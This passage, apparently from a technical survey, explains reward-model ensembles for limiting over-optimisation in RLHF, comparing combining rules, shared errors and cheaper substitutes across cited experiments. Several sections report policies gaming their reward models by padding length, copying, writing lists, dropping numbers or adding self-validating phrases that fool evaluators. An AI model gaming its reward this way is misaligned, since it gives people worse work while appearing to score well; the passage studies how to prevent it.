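A member that gives a pair of responses scores of 9 and 7 can reduce this penalty to zero by lowering both scores by 8, to 1 and −1. The difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the prediction. Because all members are trained with the same penalty, their scores for a prompt end up centred on roughly the same point. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need this correction because shifting their scores would change their predictions.

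In PEPO, Barla and colleagues make the correction after training. For each prompt, they average a member's implicit reward over the compared responses it did not train on, then subtract that average from the member's reward before taking the minimum across members. This requires held-out responses to the same prompt, so in this form it works only for prompts in the data.

Standardising each member's scores across the whole dataset, by subtracting their overall average and dividing by their spread, does not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse judges standardised in this way. Each judge can still score higher than the others on one prompt and lower on the next. These differences inflate the measured disagreement but do not change which answer to a given prompt has the highest mean score. A developer who treats all disagreement as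 uncertainty about the answer would therefore penalise some prompts needlessly.

### What each rule assumes

Averaging works when the members' errors are independent and none is enormous. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound for best-of-n with light-tailed errors. Leaving out constants that are the same for every answer to a prompt, the selected answer's combined score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

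√(2v log n)

where v plays the role of the variance of the error in the combined score. With five members whose errors are independent and equally large, v is a fifth of its value for one member. At n = 12,500, the bound falls from 4.3 to 1.9 standard deviations of a single member's error. A single reward model would have the same bound at n = 7. Real members share much of their training and usually share some of their errors, so the actual benefit is smaller.

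With heavy-tailed errors, averaging helps much less. In the earlier example with a 1/t² tail, one member overrates a response by more than 1,000 points once in a million responses. The mean of five independent members does so about once in five million, because a single member's error above 5,000 lifts the mean error above 1,000. The minimum does so only if all five members overrate the response that much, which happens about once in 10³⁰ responses. The minimum's error is still heavy-tailed, so the theorem of Kwa and colleagues still applies, but such a response would never come up in training.

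The lowest score therefore never exceeds a response's true quality as long as at least one member does not overrate that response, and it can be a different member each time. Under this condition, a policy whose lowest scores average 1.5 has an average true quality of at least 1.5, but its true quality may have been higher earlier in training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues are therefore making a slightly too strong claim when they argue, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, that over-optimisation will not occur under this condition. Suppose a response worth 3 has a lowest score of 0.5, because one member badly underrates it, and a response worth 2 has a lowest score of 1.9. A policy that moves from the first response to the second raises its proxy reward by 1.4 and lowers its true reward by 1.

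The minimum also wastes information when there is nothing to guard against. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the variance of the error is 0.20 for their mean, 0.29 for their median and 0.45 for their minimum. Taking the minimum thus protects against rare, extreme responses but makes the ranking of ordinary ones noisier. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

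With five members, the median tolerates any two errors, however large. The variance penalty instead relies on disagreement being a sign of error, and it treats one unusually low score the same as one unusually high score. No combining rule helps when all the members overrate the same response.

### A test with best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models and added ensembles. Their policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. After fine-tuning the policy on 10,000 demonstrations, they had it write two responses to each of 46,000 prompts and used the gold model to label the better one. They also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, since human labellers often disagree at about that rate. They trained proxy reward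 models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these data, usually in ensembles of five whose members differed only in their random seeds.

Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 A100 GPU-hours. PPO ran for 3,000 steps in most experiments. As a baseline, the researchers optimised against each of the five ensemble members separately and averaged the results.

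In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to any over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with more gold reward than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, though the abstract gives the maximum as 70%.

The results with noisy labels are more informative than those with clean labels. Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to observe in best-of-n with clean labels, even against a single reward model, because they lacked the resources to use a larger n. The absence of a decline there is therefore little evidence that the ensemble prevents over-optimisation.

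The percentages also make the gains look larger than they are, because the zero of a gold reward is arbitrary. The researchers report win rates too, meaning how often the gold model preferred the ensemble policy's answer to that of a single-model policy. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement. These are the results with noisy labels:

| Optimiser | Size of each member | Mean | Mean less 0.5 × variance |
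|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain in gold reward corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from using several reward models instead of one, and the variance penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points over the plain mean. In PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, and with the smallest proxies the plain mean was hardly better than a single model. The PPO win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model the researchers used for comparison, so the exact differences are uncertain, but their direction was the same at both sizes. PPO moves much further from the reference model than best-of-n does, so it has more chance to find a response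 that only one member of the ensemble overrates.

### The ensemble together with a KL penalty

In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed β = 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the final gold reward was much lower. With noisy labels, the mean did best at β = 0.1, ten times the value needed with the minimum or the variance penalty.

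The ensemble and the KL penalty complement each other. The ensemble lowers the reward for responses that only some members overrate, so the KL penalty no longer has to keep those responses rare by holding the policy close to the reference model. A β of 0.01 then leaves the policy free to make real improvements. At every value of β that the researchers tried, policies trained on the ensemble's minimum score or variance-penalised score ended with at least as much gold reward as the average policy trained on a single model. The advantage was largest when β was small.

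Disagreement between members during PPO shows how this works. When the policy trained on the mean, the variance of the members' scores roughly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. The policy was evidently moving towards responses on which the members disagreed. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. The gold reward was also higher, which suggests that the responses the policy avoided were worse. The smaller rise in variance alone would be weak evidence of this, because any policy penalised for variance should produce less of it.

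Coste and colleagues varied most of the other settings. A fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, while a fifth made little difference in most cases. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. The ensembles kept their advantage with larger proxies, more data and 35% label noise. With β = 0.01 and noisy labels, they were still stable after 10,000 PPO steps, and the researchers conclude that an ensemble removes the need for early stopping. Their experiments support this for one small policy and one gold model.

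With an ensemble, the developer doesn't have to pick a single reward model. Picking the best member would not easily have given the same protection, because validation loss, the usual test, did not reliably predict over-optimisation. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did.

Coste and colleagues describe no step for giving their ensemble members a common zero point, yet taking the minimum score worked well. One possible reason is that the members had similar constants, since they all started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. Members built from different models could not be expected to have similar constants.

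The sample answers show that the gold reward captured repetition but not factual accuracy. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained by PPO against a single reward model stated three times that Seattle-Tacoma was a hub for several airlines and a popular destination. Answers under the minimum and the variance penalty were less repetitive, but they placed the same airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, while the corresponding best-of-n answers gave 10.7 and 23.7 miles. A policy of this size may not have learned the distance, but the ensembles did not stop it from generating a made-up one.

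### Deriving the rules from a distribution over rewards

Coste and colleagues took their rules from earlier work on optimisation and offered only informal reasons for choosing among them. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p(r), and the ensemble members' scores as samples from that distribution.

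They then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q but has to pay for every nat by which Q diverges from p. With τ as the price per nat, the reward that the policy receives is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + τ × KL(Q ‖ p)]

This is the KL-penalised objective from before with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible reward by exp(−r/τ) and rescales. Substituting that distribution back in gives

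effective reward = −τ log[average of exp(−r/τ) under p]

For an ensemble, the average runs over the members' scores. When τ is very large, the adversary can afford almost no change, and the effective reward is the mean. When τ is close to zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the effective reward is the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

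effective reward = μ − σ² / (2τ)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). Applied to answers A and B, the formula gives the following values.

| τ | λ = 1/(2τ) | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | −18.8 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.12 | −199 |

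The full formula moves smoothly from the mean to the minimum. The variance penalty matches it while τ is large, but at smaller τ it falls far below the lowest score that any member gave. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem with ten members, eight of which give a suspect response a high score and two a low one. They point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a reward below the lowest of them. The scores for B are far from normally distributed, so the variance penalty is the wrong approximation for the kind of response an ensemble is meant to detect. Here the error is on the safe side, since B should get a low reward anyway.

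The full formula also distinguishes a lone high score from a lone low one. Reversing B's scores around their mean gives four members about 2.2 and one −2.8. The mean and variance stay the same, so the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 still gives −0.80. The full formula at τ = 1 gives −1.22, compared with 0.42 for B itself. The reversed scores get a lower result because an adversary looking for bad outcomes can exploit one very low score more than four mediocre ones.

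The cautious rules depend on assuming an adversary as well as uncertainty about the reward. Hahami and colleagues also consider the case where the reward is uncertain and the policy is simply the Bayesian update that Korbak and colleagues described. The signs in the formula then change, and for a normal distribution the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β), so disagreement raises it. At β = 1, answer B would have an effective reward of 3.62 and A about 1.00. Assuming an adversary is reasonable when policy training acts as a search for the reward model's errors, but it is a further assumption beyond treating the reward as uncertain.

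### Setting the strength of the penalty

Hahami and colleagues propose setting τ equal to β, which gives λ = 1/(2β) and leaves the developer one fewer setting to choose. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues' settings suggest that the two should differ. With β = 0.01, the proposed default is λ = 50, while Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 or 0.5 in their experiments. At λ = 50, a variance of 0.02 between the members' scores would lower a response's reward by one point, and the policy would mostly learn to write whatever the members agree on.

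Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so their proposal remains untested. With τ tied to β, a strong KL penalty makes all the rules approach the mean. This fits a 2023 result from Coste and colleagues, who found that the cautious rules had the largest advantage when β was small. But a strong penalty also keeps the policy near responses on which the members already agree, which would produce the same pattern without any adversary.

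The distribution of scores is also hard to estimate from a handful of members. For normally distributed scores, the typical error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)) of the true value, or about 71% for five. Skew and similar features are even harder to estimate. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance penalty over the full formula for small ensembles, despite its behaviour on skewed scores. Optimisation may also push the policy towards responses whose five scores happen to lie close together, and the estimated variance for those responses is too low.

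Even a precise variance helps only if it is large where the reward model is wrong. Hahami and colleagues say Bradley–Terry training makes this harder because the data record only which response labellers chose, not whether the choice was close or obvious. They suggest recording the judge's confidence and training on the squared difference between predicted and recorded confidence (the Brier score). The evidence that disagreement tracks error is not strong. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the uncertainty estimated by ensembles of language reward models was only weakly related to their error. Choosing new comparisons by disagreement also worked no better than choosing them at random.

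## Errors that all the reward models share

Reward models that learn from the same comparisons tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each of k members has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance of kv + k(k − 1)ρv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their mean:

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance of the mean never falls below ρv. Dividing v by this variance gives k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the effective number of members. This is the number of members with independent errors that would give an equally accurate mean.

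| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean, 5 members | Limit with many members | Effective number, 5 members | Limit with many members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20v | 0 | 5 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.36v | 0.20v | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60v | 0.50v | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.84v | 0.80v | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Correlation also weakens the bound that Afrin and Shihab prove for best-of-n. At n = 12,500, the bound for a single reward model is 4.3 standard deviations of its error. An ensemble of five lowers this to 1.9 if the members' errors are independent, but only to 2.6 if the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, and to 4.0 if ρ = 0.8.

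### A bad answer with five high scores

Suppose the five members from the earlier example also score answer D, which is long, neatly formatted and wrong. Its true quality is 0.2, but the members give it 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. They scored answer A, the decent one, at about 1.0.

| Rule | A, decent | D, bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 1.90 |
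| Mean less standard deviation | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| Mean less 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Every rule ranks D above A. The members disagree by exactly the same amount about both answers, so a larger penalty for disagreement would not change the order.

Afrin and Shihab divide the error of each reward model in an ensemble into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. If the parts are independent, averaging k models divides the variance of the individual part by k but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged. Once the models have a common zero point, their expected disagreement depends only on the individual part. The level of disagreement therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the ensemble's mean is accurate or badly wrong.

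A developer can't find the shared part of the error from the scores alone, because the scores for D would be the same if the answer were worth 2.0 and the members had made no shared error. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs outside information, such as a human rating or a checked answer, or an assumption about the members' errors.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how closely an ensemble's disagreement follows its error. They built every member from the same pretrained language model, giving each a new output layer and training it on a random half of the comparisons.

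One test used disagreement between ensemble members to decide which comparisons people should label. From a pool of almost 93,000 comparisons of summaries, the program repeatedly drew 16 at random and kept the one on which the members' predictions varied most. After it had chosen 4,096 comparisons, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on a random selection. Two other ways of choosing comparisons did no better.

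To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions, so they could calculate the error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation. The average prediction was well calibrated: its confidence matched how often it was right. The ensemble therefore estimated the uncertainty of a label fairly well, but its disagreement was a poor guide to where that estimate was wrong.

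Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models in their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. They tested the ensemble only on summaries, none of which came from a policy trained against it. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab trained policies on prompts chosen for high disagreement, but they used only three seeds, too few to show whether this helped.

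### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a text model from Google, five separate times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each result with five more seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. In two tasks, the reward models learned from human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. The third task rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, and its reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.

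The 25 models were almost interchangeable on held-out data. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that optimisation had selected. When the researchers used one of the largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, the average reward rose by 2.21 points on that model's own scores, 1.96 on the scores of models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 on the scores of models from other runs.

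Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half of the exaggeration that separate pretraining runs revealed. The full exaggeration could be larger still, since all 25 models were trained on the same comparisons. The problem also remained at larger sizes, with models from other pretraining runs showing about 80% of the gain at the smallest size and 76% at the largest.

The reward models also often disagreed about which summary was best. Two of the largest reward models chose the same summary out of 64 for 43% of prompts if they shared a pretraining run, and for 26% if they did not. The rank correlation between reward models fell as PPO training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

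The researchers then built ensembles of five. They measured how often a gold model preferred the selected response to one from the fine-tuned policy without selection. The gold model was a larger T5 trained on the same comparisons. These are the win rates with the mean rule:

| Task and size of each member | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
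| Reddit summaries, best of 64, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble did best in every row, but a larger reward model can bring a similar gain. On Reddit summaries, one reward model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as five separately pretrained ones with 770 million each. On assistant replies, the five smaller models did slightly better. The choice of rule mattered less. With the largest pretrain ensemble, all four rules reached between 88.3% and 90.0% on summaries.

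PPO moved the policies much further, and over-optimisation became visible. On Reddit summaries, with 770-million-parameter members and the mean rule, weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.03 to β = 0.01 lowered the gold reward from 1.51 to 1.43 for single reward models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for finetune ensembles, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for pretrain ensembles. With the smallest members, the pretrain ensemble's gold reward also fell, from −0.34 to −0.82. Separate pretraining therefore allowed more optimisation before the gold reward declined, but did not prevent the decline.

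The T5 gold model could share errors with the ensembles because it had learned from the same comparisons. The researchers therefore checked its results with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's ratings also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more over-optimisation in the PPO runs, so the T5 gold model had evidently missed some of the decline.

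### The exploits that survived

Even with pretrain ensembles, policies exploited some reward-model errors. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features on which the policies had moved far from the training data, and tracked them during PPO with 770-million-parameter reward models. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists.

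Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Labellers had only slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but training greatly amplified both preferences. On the news task, policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Leaving out numbers avoids getting them wrong but makes a summary less informative. Ensembles of either kind improved little on single reward models in this task. The researchers suspect that every reward model led its policy to the same simple strategy of writing less.

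The lists are a less clear case of a shared error. Only three of the five ensemble members, used alone, produced policies that wrote lists about half the time. When the scores are averaged, three high scores can outweigh two ordinary ones. Using the minimum score instead might have made lists rarer, but the researchers tracked these features only for the mean. The minimum would probably have helped less with the news summaries, which became shorter and lost numbers under every member.

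### Why members agree far from the data

The reward models in an ensemble can agree even on responses very unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy into a region where all the members extrapolate the same trend and make the same error.

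Suppose the longest answers in the training data are 50 words longer than average. True quality rises by 0.01 points per extra word up to that length, then stays at 0.5. The ensemble's five members learn to add 0.009, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.011 points per extra word, and they keep adding points beyond 50 words because the training data don't show quality levelling off. They therefore give an answer 300 words longer than average between 2.7 and 3.3 points, although its true quality is 0.5.

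All the members give longer answers a higher reward because they were trained on the same data. Their different seeds only slightly changed how fast the reward rises with length. If the ensemble uses the lowest reward from any member, each extra word still adds 0.009 points. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty starts to discourage extra words only when the answer is 25,000 words longer than average.

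A KL penalty can help even when the reward models in an ensemble agree, but it measures distance from the reference model, and the responses in the comparisons used to train the reward models often come from other models. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that account for distance from those comparisons.

### Why artificial labels gave a better result

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported more favourable results with finetune ensembles, even though their members should share more errors than those of a pretrain ensemble. However, its experiment was less able to expose shared errors.

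The experiment's gold model produced the labels and also judged the results, so any bias in the labels counted as true quality. If the gold model overrated long answers, a policy that wrote long answers would have scored well. With human labels, a policy can follow a bias in the comparisons and produce text that people would find worse.

The simulated labelling mistakes were also the kind that ensembles handle best. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the mistakes favoured no particular type of response. Members with different seeds can fit such noise differently, and averaging removes some of it. But human mistakes often have a pattern. Gleave and Irving recall an early project that used 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and its policy learned to copy the article's opening sentences. The researchers blamed hurried labellers, who had used copying as a quick sign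 of accuracy. Any reward model trained on those labels would probably learn to reward copying, whatever its seed.

Training length may matter too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at several values of β. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward and the divergence during a run, so some of their policies may not yet have found the best exploit at a given divergence. However, Coste and colleagues used a harder best-of-n test, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt compared with Eisenstein and colleagues' 64. Their result is good evidence that an ensemble can remove errors specific to one member, but provides little evidence about errors that come from the labels.

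### What the covariance analysis guarantees

Afrin and Shihab give a limit on how much quality best-of-n can lose because of the remaining errors. If the error in the mean score has variance w, the chosen response falls short of the best of the n responses by at most

2√(2w log n)

on average. With five members and ρ = 0.2, w is 0.36v. Lower correlation reduces the possible loss, and a larger n raises it slowly. The researchers checked the bound in 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors. The actual loss never exceeded 12% of the bound, so the bound is safe in that setting but very loose.

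The guarantee assumes that the members' errors are light-tailed, both individually and when combined, and that w reflects how quickly the tails shrink. A variance estimated from ordinary responses doesn't establish this. The guarantee also covers responses from a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and stay light-tailed given everything the search has found so far. PPO can easily violate this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the members overrate. The analysis therefore gives no guarantee for a policy that keeps training against an ensemble.

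A developer also needs to know true quality to estimate w. If the developer uses an outside judge's scores instead, the judge's mistakes are indistinguishable from an error that all the members share. In a simulation where the shared error had a variance of 0.625, noise with a variance of 0.5 in the judge's scores raised the estimate to 1.12. Combining two outside judges brought it back to 0.62, but only because their errors were independent. Two real reward models used as outside judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which casts doubt on using either as a measure of quality.

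Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models from three model families and found that they were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. They measured error against a single outside reward model, so some of the apparent shared error may have been that model's own. They also used the ensemble to choose the best of 32 responses from each of two small language models. Averaging the four scores reduced the overstatement of quality by 33% and 46% compared with using one member alone, but it reduced the loss of quality relative to the best available response by only 10% and 16%.

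A test on school maths needed no outside judge because the correct answers were known. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of all problems, compared with 10.8% for the highest minimum score and 7.5% for the best single reward model, which was chosen on separate data. No rule clearly beat the mean, not even rules that weighted the models by how their errors were correlated. Averaged over all possible choices of member, using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

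The researchers also derived a bound that assumes the scores have a fixed range instead of light tails. When they estimated the variance from 80 pairs of maths answers, this bound never ruled out anything beyond what the range already did. They calculate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Judges from different developers

If reward models trained from different seeds share too many errors, models from different companies may too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this figure above 2.6.

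All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. Kohli estimates that only 7% to 14% of this gap arises because some items are hard for every judge. Established methods for weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap. The panel also had an effective size of only 2.0 on RewardBench, a set of response pairs used to test reward models.

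Recent results also suggest that judges share many errors, though the amount varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means that together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

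On some tasks, reward models have more varied biases. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained image generators to fill in missing parts of pictures, using several reward models to choose the preferred images. PickScore gave higher scores to dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, while other reward models had different biases. Averaging their choices gave the best results across the benchmarks and generators tested. The researchers think the biases cancelled out, which is plausible, but the results don't prove it.

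These judging tests use fixed material, whereas a policy in training can search for whatever its judges have in common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths and rewarded it when four evaluators considered its answer correct. One evaluator was the policy itself, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of the log probabilities that the evaluators gave to "Yes", which is more cautious than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators gave 0.99 and one gave 0.01, the reward would be the same as if all four had given 0.31.

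Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the answers were wrong. In a similar run where the policy was its own only evaluator, it repeated its final answer or added phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Using four model families made the reward smoother during training but did not prevent the collapse.

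A small amount of outside information helped much more. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. The method requires some answers known to be correct, which are easier to get in school maths than in open-ended writing.

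## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble can remove errors specific to one reward model, but a full one takes much more memory and compute. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory, so five take up about 70, on top of the policy, the reference model and the value function. All five must also score every response. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that one reward model with 1.1 billion parameters scored a batch of 32 responses in 0.38 seconds, while four took 1.54 seconds. Training four took about four hours instead of one.

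Cheaper methods share most or all of one network. These are estimates of their running costs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model whose last layer returns 4,096 numbers:

| Method | Memory | Passes per response | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full reward models | 70 GB | 5 | Disagreement |
| Five output heads on one network | 14.0 GB | 1 | Disagreement |
| One network with a last-layer estimate | 14.1 GB | 1 | A formula |
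| Five LoRA adapters on one network | 14.2 GB | 5 | Disagreement |
| Five sets of weights averaged into one | 14.0 GB | 1 | None |
| Eight experts merged into one | 14.0 GB | 1 | None |

The risk is that members with more in common make more of the same errors.

### Several heads on one network

In a reward model, a large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. An output layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to give the score. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three heads and used the lowest of their scores as the reward. The large network processes each response only once, and each extra head adds only a few thousand multiplications.

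They compared the three heads with three full reward models and with a single one, all built on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. The gold reward came from a 6.7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell during PPO. It held up better with three heads, about as well as with the full ensemble. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a network, because the two ensembles also differed in training length. The heads needed only one pass over the comparisons, while the full reward models needed three and did not prevent over-optimisation after one.

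Ahmed and colleagues suppose that different starting weights make the heads diverse enough, but they did not measure how alike the heads' errors were. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because if the shared network gives a good answer and a bad one the same features, each head scores the two answers equally. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge the weak link between disagreement and error that Gleave and Irving found, and suggest that heads work better on open-ended instructions than on summaries, which they did not test.

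### Uncertainty from the last layer

The comparisons leave some of a head's weights poorly determined, and this is where heads on one network can differ. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate the resulting uncertainty from a single trained reward model:

U = g √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

Here e is the list of features of the new response, and the sum runs over the features eᵢ of every response in the comparisons. I is the identity matrix, c is a positive number that keeps M invertible, and g sets how cautious the estimate is. M measures how thoroughly the data cover each feature and each combination of features. If the head's weights were drawn at random with covariance g²M⁻¹, U would be the standard deviation of the score, so it is like the disagreement among infinitely many heads drawn this way.

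Suppose there are only two features and c is 1. Over all the comparisons, the squares of the first feature add up to 99, the squares of the second add up to 3, and the products of the two add up to zero. M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of g√(1/100), or 0.1g, while a response with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of g√(1/4), or 0.5g, because the data contain much less of the second feature.

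The developer calculates M⁻¹ once. With 4,096 features, each estimate then takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with roughly 7 billion per token for the network.

Zhang and colleagues prove that U plus a constant bounds the error of the score with high probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The labels affect U only through the features and g, so a mistake shared by all the labellers need not raise U. M is also built from individual responses, although comparisons only give information about the differences between them. If both responses in every pair were polite, the data would contain no evidence about the value of politeness, yet politeness would count as well covered in M.

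The researchers trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, using a 7-billion-parameter proxy and gold models with 13 billion parameters. They then measured the correlation between each uncertainty estimate and the gap between proxy and gold reward:

| Uncertainty estimate | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7B reward model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement of three full 7B reward models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
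| Disagreement of three full 3B reward models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The single network did at least as well as three of the same size. These figures are far higher than Gleave and Irving's for individual comparisons. However, the gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow during PPO, and two quantities that rise together correlate strongly whatever the cause. This is good evidence that U rises as over-optimisation sets in, but weaker evidence that U can be used to identify the overrated responses within a batch.

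Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on human preferences and lowered each response's reward according to U. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The policy trained with this penalty beat one trained with the three 3B reward models by 39.5% to 31.0% on assistant replies and by 64% to 26% on summaries; the rest were ties.

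The full method, AdvPO, is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. A separate penalty uses the worst plausible head weights for each response, so the weights can change from one response to the next. AdvPO instead uses one set of plausible weights for all responses, chosen to make the policy look as bad as possible relative to reference answers, such as the preferred ones in the data. On summaries, AdvPO beat a version without reference answers by 74% to 17%, so its results don't measure the value of the uncertainty estimate alone.

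### Several LoRA adapters on one frozen network

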